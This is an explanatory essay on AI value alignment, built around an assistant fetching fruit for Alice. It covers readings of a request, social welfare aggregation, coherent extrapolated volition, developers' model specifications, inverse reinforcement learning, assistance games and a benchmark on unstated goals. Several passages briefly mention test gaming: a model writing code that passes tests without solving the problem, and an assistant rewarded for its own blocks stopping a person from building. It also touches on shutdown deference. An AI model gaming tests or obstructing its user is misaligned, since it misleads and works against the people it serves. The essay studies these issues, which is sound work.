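Using Alice's informed preferences resolves the wax and allergy cases, because in both she lacks information. It helps less when her ends are bad. On David Hume's view of reason, someone can be fully informed and rational about means while wanting to hurt herself or others. Kant, Derek Parfit and others argue that rationality also rules out some ends, so a person who neglects her health and friends to count blades of grass is making a mistake. Gabriel thinks this idea of rationality is too contested to build on.

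People disagree less about interests, since most accept that health and shelter belong in a good life. An assistant that served Alice's interests would not help her harm herself. But Alice is not entitled to everything that is in her interest. Stealing Ben's pear, for example, might do her good. Gabriel therefore favours the last reading, in which moral principles determine how much weight intentions, preferences and interests get. One such principle is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm somebody else. The difficulty is deciding which principles to use and who should choose them. Gabriel argues that we should use a fair process to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than look for the true moral theory.

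For most afternoon snacks, these distinctions don't matter, because the apple Alice asks for is also the one she means, would want if informed and may have. The readings differ when something is wrong, such as wax or an allergy, but the assistant can often avoid choosing between them by telling her about the problem. Once Alice has heard about the wax, the test result and Ben's pear, she can state her informed preference herself.

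Researchers often leave the choice of target unstated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They decided to check whether each paper defined or engaged with human values only after a first pass found so few that did. Their sample probably leans towards preferences, because they drew it from papers citing four influential ones, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. But those influential papers also helped shape how companies train their models.

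### When the pear belongs to Ben

Ben did not ask for anything, and five of the six rows in the table can be filled in without mentioning him. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Only social alignment accounts for externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated for them.

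In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and changes nothing, the same system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment, which a better understanding of his wants would not fix.

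Economists would compare the options with a social welfare function, which combines the utilities of everyone affected into one score. Suppose Alice and Ben value two of the options as follows.

| | Alice | Ben | Sum | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Alice the pear | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Give Alice the soup | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A directly aligned assistant gives Alice the pear, and so does a utilitarian one, which maximises total utility. An assistant that maximises the utility of the worse-off person (the rule economists associate with John Rawls) brings the soup. Neither social rule accounts for the fact that the pear belongs to Ben, which most people would think settles the matter.

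There is a well-known argument for some version of the sum. Assume that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the AI's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Assume also that whenever everybody prefers one prospect to another, the AI does as well. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

*U*(*o*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*o*) + *a*₂*U*₂(*o*) + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*U*<sub>n</sub>(*o*).

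The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a decision-maker who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should assume she was equally likely to be any of them. With equal weights, Alice gets the pear, but she gets the soup if Ben's weight is more than 1.25 times hers.

Combining people's wants is harder if the assistant has only their rankings and not comparable numbers. When three people vote on pairs of options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as Condorcet noticed in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later showed that no general method of combining rankings that meets some modest conditions can guarantee a consistent group ranking, unless it lets one person dictate.

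Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker requirement. People who cannot agree on a complete ranking often agree on parts of it, such as that saving lives is good, and a system counts as socially aligned if it never contradicts those parts. In Alice's house, everybody might agree that the assistant should not take Ben's food without asking, but disagree about biscuits and soup. The assistant would then have to follow the rule about Ben's food but would have some freedom on the rest. The agreed part tends to shrink as the group grows. This approach leaves the contested questions to politics, where Korinek and Balwit think they belong.

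People can agree and still be wrong. If most of the people labelling harmful text are insensitive to some kind of discrimination, a system trained on their majority verdict will be too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving more say to the people whom the harm would affect, who also tend to know more about it. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, rejects aggregated preferences as a target, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences frequently drive societies towards dysfunction. That is a sweeping claim about history, and anyone who accepts it still has to say whose judgement should replace the preferences.

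Alice could also remove the conflict herself by caring about Ben's welfare exactly as much as her own, since direct and social alignment would then coincide. Relying on this would be rash. Korinek and Balwit point out that an altruist who operates a powerful system effectively becomes a dictator if she is mistaken about what others want.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal, Yudkowsky's (2004) coherent extrapolated volition, makes all of these choices at once. He defined it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. A system with this goal would predict what people would want under those conditions, act where their predicted wishes converge, and hold back where they conflict. Korinek and Balwit class it as a form of social alignment because it concerns "our" wish rather than an operator's.

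If Alice knew more, she would lose the wants involving the wax and the allergy, and if she were more the person she wishes to be, she would no longer want the biscuits. Growing up further together might improve her relations with Ben. The approach is appealing because a society whose morals were badly wrong could still end up with a system that did better.

Philosophers had already found serious problems with the underlying idea that a person's good consists in what she would want if fully informed. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asked how anybody could become informed in the way required. To compare two lives, the idealised Alice must know what each is like from the inside. If she experiences them one after another, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones, and some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, she cannot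 properly appreciate a sheltered life after living a thousand worldly ones. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and then recovers all the memories together, there is little reason to trust her judgement after such a shock. Sobel also worried that she might see her ordinary self much as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

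Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what a person makes of information depends on her temperament and outlook. Someone who could fully take in every possible life would have to be so different from Alice that it is unclear why Alice should care what this person wants.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), raised a different problem. There are many ways to idealise someone, and they may produce different results. Alice might reflect alone or in company, for a year or for a million years, reading the arguments in one order or another. If the results differ, we need some way to choose the right procedure. Her present attitudes may not settle it, and using her idealised attitudes would be circular. Edelman and colleagues make a related complaint about attempts to clean up preferences before satisfying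 them. Deciding what counts as "full information", or as a distorting condition that should disqualify a choice, requires a judgement about human flourishing that the preferences themselves don't supply.

Sobel's practical puzzles may have less force against a machine that predicts what Alice would want, because it need not make one human mind experience many different lives, though it would still need some rule for combining what it learned. Rosati's objection is weaker if the question is what the informed Alice would want for the ordinary Alice, rather than for herself, a refinement that Peter Railton had made in the 1980s. Some of the objection remains, because the advice still comes from a stranger, even if it is good. A designer can answer Carlsmith that the system should act only where a wide range of reasonable idealisations agree, which extends the idea of coherence from different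 people to different versions of one person. This restriction may leave the system with very little to do, and somebody must still decide which idealisations are reasonable.

The objections are strongest when the idealised person differs most from the real one. Alice is still recognisably herself after learning two facts about apples, and she can confirm within seconds a prediction of what she would then want. Nobody can confirm what she would want after a million years of reflection. An assistant that relies only on predictions of the first kind avoids most of these problems, but it also gives up the hope of correcting mistakes that everybody currently makes.

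### The case against preferences

Most of the readings so far treat Alice's preferences, perhaps after some repairs, as the thing to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong starting point because they derive from people's values and reasons. Alice prefers fruit to biscuits because she cares about her health, and she may care about her health so that she can look after her children. A utility function records her ranking but not the reasons for it, which she would consult if her circumstances changed.

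Preferences may also be incomplete. Alice may prefer neither of two careers without being indifferent between them, since a small rise in salary for one would not make her prefer it. A single scale can't represent this. Her preferences also vary by context and respond to other people. A parent's concern for a child, for example, is partly a preference about someone else's life. If several sets of preferences conflict, the preferences alone can't determine which set a system should follow.

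The paper's alternative is to align a system with the standards that suit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits its uncertainty about what Alice wants, and is wary of assuming that a preference she has in one context holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It respects her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and leaves them room to develop. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone and refuse to hurt that person itself. The people affected would set the standards by agreement.

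Current practice somewhat resembles this. Companies commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. These people mostly judge which output is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would enjoy, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. On this account, the method was never aimed at satisfying anyone's preferences, even if its inventors described it that way.

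A defender of preferences has some good answers. The paper concedes that preferences can be an adequate target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one consideration off against another. Bringing fruit is surely such a task. The paper also grants that informed preferences account for changes of mind that come from learning, and that a utility function can give weight to other people's utilities. The good assistant must still learn what Alice prefers in order to assist her.

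The defender can also ask where the standards get their authority. If they bind the assistant because the people affected agreed to them, then they still seem to rest on preferences, in this case about how assistants should behave. Critics would reply that agreement involves giving reasons, and that a person who rejects a rule as unfair is doing more than reporting a taste. Edelman and colleagues use free speech as an example. One group defends it as a means to truth, and another wants limits on it to protect human dignity. If we recorded only how each group ranks the options, their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, such as liking different flavors of ice cream.

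For an afternoon's choices among a few kinds of fruit, a ranking captures nearly everything that matters about Alice's wants. The critique has much more force against a system that manages her life for years, because her values have time to change and the system will meet situations that her past rankings don't cover. General-purpose assistants are usually of this second kind.

### How developers tell models to read a request

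Two large AI companies publish documents on how their models should treat requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-access Claude models. It combines several of Gabriel's targets and doesn't treat any single one as the true meaning of a request.

The model should attend to a user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. The model should also consider the final goal behind the request. A user who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs, though not necessarily fix them. It should also respect background standards that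 the user would never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.

Two further considerations, autonomy and wellbeing, can conflict. Respecting autonomy means that the model can object to how a user wants the bug fixed but should still fix it the user's way. Caring about wellbeing means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Anthropic considers reliance on the model acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Many people who ask for code are happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get a different kind of help.

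The document also says that the model should choose the most plausible interpretation of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user asks it to edit code so that the tests pass, and it can't find a good general solution, it should tell the user so rather than write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

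Anthropic distinguishes between people whose instructions its models should follow and people whose interests they should consider. The first group, called "principals", consists of Anthropic, businesses that build on its models, and users. If Alice is the user, Ben is not a principal, so the model needn't obey him, but it should still care about his wellbeing. When it negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing their interests. The model should also give businesses some benefit of the doubt. If an airline tells it not to discuss the weather, it should assume there is a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to give authoritative advice about delays, and tell a customer who asks that it can't discuss the subject.

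An assistant that followed all this would probably tell Alice that the apple is wax and that her test shows an allergy, mention that the pear is Ben's, and let her decide. It would not bring the soup unasked. A given model may not behave this way, and Anthropic acknowledges that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on where an instruction comes from. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each policy and instruction has a level of authority. When instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, the model should follow a "Chain of Command" and give priority to the letter and the spirit of the instruction with higher authority. A safety boundary therefore outranks a user's request for help making a bomb, however clearly the model understands the request.

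The Model Spec also covers instructions that leave out details, especially when the model is acting on someone's behalf rather than just answering questions. OpenAI expects the model to fill in those details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. If Alice says only "get me something to eat", the assistant should be willing to pick a fruit without asking her questions first, but it should be much more reluctant to take Ben's fruit.

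## Inferring the want from what Alice says and does

Once a designer has decided which of Alice's wants should count, the assistant still has to find out what she wants at a given time. It can hear what she says and see which fruit she takes, but it cannot observe what she wants. To infer that, it needs an account of how people's wants lead to their behaviour, so that it can reason backwards from her behaviour to her wants.

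### Inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. In the fruit example, the behaviour is Alice's choice at the fruit bowl, and the candidate explanations are *U*<sub>apple</sub> and *U*<sub>pear</sub>.

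Every method of this kind relies on a behavioural model, a rule that predicts what a person with given wants would do. In the simplest model, people always do whatever best satisfies their wants. An assistant using it would become certain that Alice preferred apples as soon as she took one. If she then took a pear by mistake, the assistant could not explain it.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the method. One is imitation, where a robot copies an expert at some task, and a wrong reward function does little harm as long as the copy is good. The other is learning what somebody prefers, which requires the reward function itself to be right. The assistant needs the second because it will do things Alice never does herself, such as ordering a week's fruit.

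### The noisy-choice formula

A more forgiving model assumes that people usually choose what they want but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when more is at stake:

P(choice) is proportional to exp(*b* × utility).

Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. The number *b* measures how reliably a person's choices follow her wants. When *b* is 0 she chooses at random, and as *b* grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

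To keep the numbers small, let the fruit Alice wants have a utility of 1 instead of 10, and the other fruit 0. (Only the product of *b* and the utility matters, so a *b* of 2 here does the same work as a *b* of 0.2 on the earlier scale.) If *b* is 2 and Alice wants the apple, the probability that she takes it is

*e*² / (*e*² + *e*⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88.

If she wants the pear, the probability that she takes the apple anyway is 0.12. Suppose the assistant begins with even odds and sees her take the apple. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants it becomes

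(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

If she takes the apple again the next day, the same calculation starts from 0.88 and gives 0.98. An assistant that started from 0.7, as in the earlier example, would reach about 0.95 after seeing her take the apple once.

The value of *b* determines how much the assistant learns from each choice.

| *b* | After one apple | After two apples |
|---|---|---|
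| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

The formula also covers speech if we treat a sentence as something Alice chooses to say. People seldom say "apple" when they mean "pear", so a designer might use a *b* of 5 for a spoken request and 2 for reaching into the fruit bowl.

Now suppose that Alice wants the pear but takes whichever fruit is nearer, which is the apple. After five afternoons, an assistant with a *b* of 2 puts the probability that she wants the apple at 0.99995. Its arithmetic is correct, but watching her for longer would only make it more confident in the wrong answer. If somebody then swapped the bowls, she would take pears, and after five more afternoons the assistant's estimate would be back at 0.5.

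A better model would include the effort of reaching. Suppose that going to the farther bowl reduces Alice's utility by 3 units. She would then take the nearer apple 99.97% of the time if she wanted it, and 98.2% of the time if she wanted the pear. Seeing her take the apple therefore raises the probability that she wants it only from 0.5 to 0.504. But if she walks past the apples and takes a pear, the probability that she wants the pear rises to 0.98.

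This fix works only if someone has thought to account for effort and has estimated it roughly correctly. Alice may also take the apple because she misread a label, or out of habit.

### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant watches Alice without interacting with her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this to align a system. The first is that the system might adopt the reward function it infers as its own. A robot that watched people in the morning would then want coffee for itself, when it should want the people to have coffee.

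The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes a person acts as efficiently as she would if nobody were learning from her. But someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to work inefficiently, stopping to explain each step and show it where the spare supplies are.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. At the start, a value is drawn at random for *θ*, which stands for what the person wants and plays the same role as *w* in *U*(*o*; *w*). In each round, each player sees the state of the world, acts, and sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and *θ*.

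| | Alice | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what Alice wants | Yes | No, but knows how likely each want was at the start |
| Sees the world and the other's actions | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to maximise | Alice's utility | Alice's utility |

Alice's behaviour is evidence because she knows *θ* and acts on it. The shared reward gives the assistant a reason to learn and Alice a reason to teach, so the designer doesn't have to reward either separately. It can also give the assistant reasons to ask or defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's beliefs about *θ*. The assistant therefore doesn't need to remember which fruit Alice took on which day, as long as it remembers the resulting probability of 0.98.

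This version of the paperclips-and-staples game uses fruit instead. Alice is planning a party. An apple is worth *θ* to her and a pear is worth 1 − *θ*, and the assistant starts by thinking every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Alice picks two pieces of fruit, and then the assistant orders either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose that *θ* is 0.52, so she likes apples slightly more. If she ignores the assistant, she picks two apples, worth 1.04. The assistant learns only that *θ* is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and orders 90 apples, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she picks one of each instead, worth 1, the assistant infers that she likes them about equally and orders 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own choice but gains 3.2 on the order. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) puts it, the person has an incentive to behave informatively.

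Alice's signal works only if the assistant reads it as she intends. If the assistant thought she had picked one of each because the shop had run out of apples, her small sacrifice would achieve nothing. A best pair of strategies is the best that two players could do with perfect coordination before the game began, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real system would have to cope without such coordination.

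*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the game leaves out important details. In the game, an efficient solution might be for the person to transmit *θ* at the start, after which both players would maximise a reward function they both know. But a real Alice can't write down her utility function. The game shows why communication is valuable but leaves open how people can communicate their intentions well, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

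Solving the game also takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Their method also drops the assumption that the person is rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the simulated person taught the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

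### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person in the video game Minecraft sees the blueprint of a house and builds it in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it cannot see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change.

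PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but even the best version of PPO built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

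Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to compare plans. They tested this assistant with a simulated person, alongside two others trained in ways similar to the early stages of training a language model.

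| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what builders do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the game-trained assistant and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, the game-trained assistant 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the game-trained assistant than alone.

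The game-trained assistant learned well from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. A system that assumes people act for reasons can treat one broken block as evidence of how high the person wants the walls.

The result shows that a system can infer a very detailed want from behaviour. But the want was unusually easy to define in this experiment, because each participant had an exact blueprint that never changed, and a block either matched it or didn't. Alice has no such blueprint for her diet, so what she wants is harder to define. The comparison also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to this game.

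They suggest training language models in a similar way. The moves would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had done the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to give an answer that merely looked good to the user. They have not yet built this system.

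### Telling wants from mistakes

Several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, and some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling all of Alice's utilities and halving *b* would not change her choices or her ranking of the fruits. Watching her in more situations can resolve other ambiguities, as it did when the bowls were moved and she took the nearer fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify an ambiguity that more observation cannot resolve. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) gives the behaviour the system observes. But for any pair that fits, an opposite pair fits equally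 well, in which she wants the reverse and is as bad at getting what she wants as she was good at it in the first pair.

In the noisy-choice formula, if we replace Alice's utilities with their negatives and change *b* from 2 to −2, every prediction stays the same. The two minus signs cancel, because exp(−2 × −1) equals exp(2 × 1). The same choices could therefore mean that she likes apples and usually gets what she wants, or that she dislikes apples and usually gets what she doesn't want.

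Some further explanations also fit perfectly.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The apple | She usually takes what she wants |
| To avoid the apple | She usually takes what she doesn't want |
| Nothing | She takes the apple whatever her wants are |
| To do whatever she is doing at each moment | She always does what she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by algorithmic complexity, or program length. On that measure, the first row has no real advantage over the second, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other. The natural response, preferring the simplest explanation, therefore doesn't settle the choice, even though most people would say the first row is obviously simpler.

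The last two rows may even be simpler than the truth. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "She does this whatever she wants" adds almost nothing to the description, while a realistic explanation must add many details, such as how large each of her biases is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

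This part of the argument is less certain than the part about minus signs, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture the claim about realistic explanations. But the minus signs alone are enough to cause trouble, since a system that mistook Alice's wants for their opposites would do the worst possible thing for her.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it cannot get from observation alone. In the fruit example, one such assumption is that *b* is positive. People must already make assumptions like this, because they constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. If Alice curses after biting into the wax apple, everyone present will conclude that she made a mistake, not that she wanted wax.

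Language models help here because their training data are full of such judgements. People write that they ate the biscuits out of boredom, or that a friend keeps dating men she doesn't like. A model trained to continue such sentences learns something about which explanations people find reasonable. This gives designers a way to supply the assumptions without listing them. The theorem still holds, since writing is also behaviour, and taking "I was just being lazy" as a sincere report is itself an assumption. The model also learns people's disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values.

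### When the model of the person is wrong

A sensible assumption such as "people usually choose what they want" can still be wrong in detail. Skalse and Abate worked out mathematically which errors the standard behavioural models can tolerate, given unlimited data.

The noisy-choice model can tolerate some mistakes, unlike the model in which people always choose perfectly, which tolerates none. If Alice has some chance of taking every action, the noisy-choice model correctly identifies her best actions exactly when her most likely action in every situation is also the best one for her. Her mistakes can therefore follow a very different pattern from the one in the model's formula. The condition fails if she most often takes the nearer apple out of habit but would be happier walking to the pear.

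Ranking all possible courses of action correctly is more demanding than finding the best one. The only error the noisy-choice model can then contain is a wrong value of *b*. An assistant that used 5 when the true value was 2 would become confident too quickly, but it would still rank Alice's options in the right order.

None of the standard models guarantees the right answer if the system misjudges how much the person discounts the future. Suppose Alice can have an apple today, worth 1 to her, or a pear tomorrow, worth 1.8. If she counts tomorrow's pleasures at half value, the pear is worth only 0.9 today, so she takes the apple. An assistant that assumed she cared equally about both days would conclude that she liked apples more.

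The same is true when the system is wrong about the effects of actions, or when those effects change. This matters for any assistant because its help changes the situation. When Alice fetches her own fruit, walking to the pear may take more effort than the pear is worth to her, so the apple really is her best choice. When the assistant fetches it for her, the pear is better. An assistant that had learned only that Alice takes apples would miss this.

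These results concern exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct answer. They later examined smaller and larger errors separately in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They define a distance between two reward functions that is zero when both rank every course of action alike, and study how far the inferred function can be from the true one. Their analysis suggests that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred wants.

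That describes what can happen, but not how often. The Minecraft study gives some practical evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how people build. Two assumed that builders act perfectly or nearly so, three learned to copy the recordings, and three combined copying with planning. The table includes at least one from each group. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted what people did when they built alone.

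| Model of the person | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Rational (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Copies people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Copies people and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The rational models built much too fast and predicted people badly. The copying model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with rational or nearly rational models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best. Training with a model that made realistic mistakes therefore produced a better assistant, although the recordings came from only five people.

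A language model can represent a person in more detail than any short formula can. Its training text covers habits, moods and procrastination, so it can consider explanations for Alice's behaviour that no designer listed. This should reduce the most obvious errors but cannot remove them all, and the mathematical results offer little reassurance about the rest. General knowledge may also mislead a system about an individual. Most people who skip lunch are busy, but Alice may be fasting, and a model that assumed the usual reason would then be wrong about her until it asked.

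### Finding Alice's apple in the system's model

Even a system with a perfect account of Alice's reasoning would also have to translate her wants, which concern things as she pictures them, into its own model of the world. She thinks in terms of apples, friends and fresh air, while the system may represent the world as patterns in camera images, or as something no person has a word for. To give her an apple, it has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the apple in hers.

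John Wentworth named this the pointers problem in a 2020 post. He argued that people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world, many of which they never observe directly. If Alice wants her sister to be happy, her want is about her sister and not just about what Alice will see or hear. She would be unhappy to learn that the assistant had arranged for her to get cheerful letters while her sister was miserable.

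Researchers often use a strawberry to illustrate a small version of the problem. Suppose we want a system to hand somebody a strawberry, and we ignore side effects, ethics and whether she should have one. We train it by holding real strawberries in front of its camera. The system might learn the concept of a strawberry, but other concepts also fit all the examples. It might instead learn "whatever looks like this to the camera", which would include a plastic strawberry, or "whatever people hold up during training".

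The trainer can respond by choosing examples that separate the candidates, such as plastic strawberries marked as wrong. This works only for the differences that somebody thinks of, so it resembles the earlier problem of listing exceptions to a rule, except that the exceptions now concern what a word refers to.

A second reply is that different minds studying the same world will tend to form many of the same concepts. Apples have enough in common that both a child and a neural network have reason to group them together. Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, a capable system will already have something close to Alice's concept of an apple, and the designer only has to identify it. Language models are some evidence for the hypothesis, since they use words such as "apple" and "fake" much as people do. An assistant built on one would need little training to know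 that a wax apple is no use to a hungry person.

The hypothesis is more doubtful for unusual cases and abstract wants. Two concepts of an apple can agree on every ordinary apple but differ on one grown from cells in a laboratory. A system that searches hard for easy ways to satisfy a request is more likely than a person to find such cases. Sometimes nothing in an accurate model corresponds to what Alice wants. Suppose she asks for the kind of apple she ate as a child, but she has merged two varieties in her memory. The assistant could find a perfect match for either and still not know which would please her. Learning more botany would not help it decide, but it could tell her about the two varieties and let her taste both.

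### Testing language models on unstated goals

People also leave things out of their requests because they are wrong about what a system knows or can do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on her credit card. The chatbot achieves her stated goal of paying the rent, but it pays at once from her current account, which she didn't want, and leaves her with overdraft fees.

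Researchers tested whether language models could infer a user's missing goals in 500 planning problems of five standard types: stacking blocks, serving snacks to children, delivering packages, operating planetary rovers and operating satellites. The user had two to six goals in each problem, but the researchers left at least one off the list they gave the model. They also gave the user some false beliefs about the starting situation. The model saw the actual starting situation, the user's version of it and the plan the user expected, and had to name all the user's goals.

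The user's plan is useful evidence because their goals must be among the facts that would be true at the end of it. But some of those facts are only side effects. If Alice plans to walk to the orchard and pick an apple, she will end up with an apple and muddy shoes, and the assistant has to work out that she doesn't want the muddy shoes.

In the first experiment, the models had to answer straight away, and none asked a question unprompted. In the second, the researchers told them to ask questions first, and another language model that knew the goals answered in the user's place. An answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and nothing else. The table shows the percentage of problems that two of the models got right when their instructions were otherwise identical.

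| Type of problem | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a great deal with blocks, but otherwise it made little difference to Gemma and mostly made Qwen worse. One reason is that both models added false goals more often after receiving the answers. Qwen added them in about 11% of its responses without questions and 36% with questions. This is like asking Alice about lunch and then concluding that she wants everything she mentioned.

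The simulated user makes the results harder to interpret. It sometimes listed the goals outright, which left the model nothing to infer, and at other times gave wrong or misleading answers. A real person might do either less often. The models were also fairly small ones that anyone can download, and Sikes and Sreedharan leave paid models to future work. Some runs failed to finish, so the percentages with and without questions don't cover exactly the same problems.

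The study also provides little evidence about how much it helps to know a lot about people. A model could infer from general knowledge that a bank customer would rather avoid overdraft fees. General knowledge doesn't help it infer whether a user wants block 3 on top of block 4, because the researchers chose the missing goals at random. The low scores therefore show that these models were poor at inferring the goals behind an unfamiliar plan. They might do much better with Alice's fruit, because millions of other people have written down most of what she leaves unsaid.

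## Acting, asking or deferring while the want is uncertain

An assistant that is unsure what Alice wants can ask her. If it thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she wants the apple, asking first gains 3 over bringing the apple, minus the inconvenience of the interruption. If that inconvenience is 1, the assistant should ask whenever its probability for the likelier fruit is below 0.9. If seeing her take an apple raises its estimate to 0.95, asking would gain only 0.5, so it should stop asking.

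The assistant could also defer, which means proposing an action and abiding by Alice's approval or refusal. With the fruit, deferring is worth 7, the same as acting, because refusing the apple leaves her with no fruit, which is worth 0 to her, just as the wrong fruit was. Deferring is better than acting when an unwanted action, such as cutting down her apple tree, would leave her worse off than no action. Researchers have mostly studied the most serious version of this, in which a person refuses by switching the machine off.

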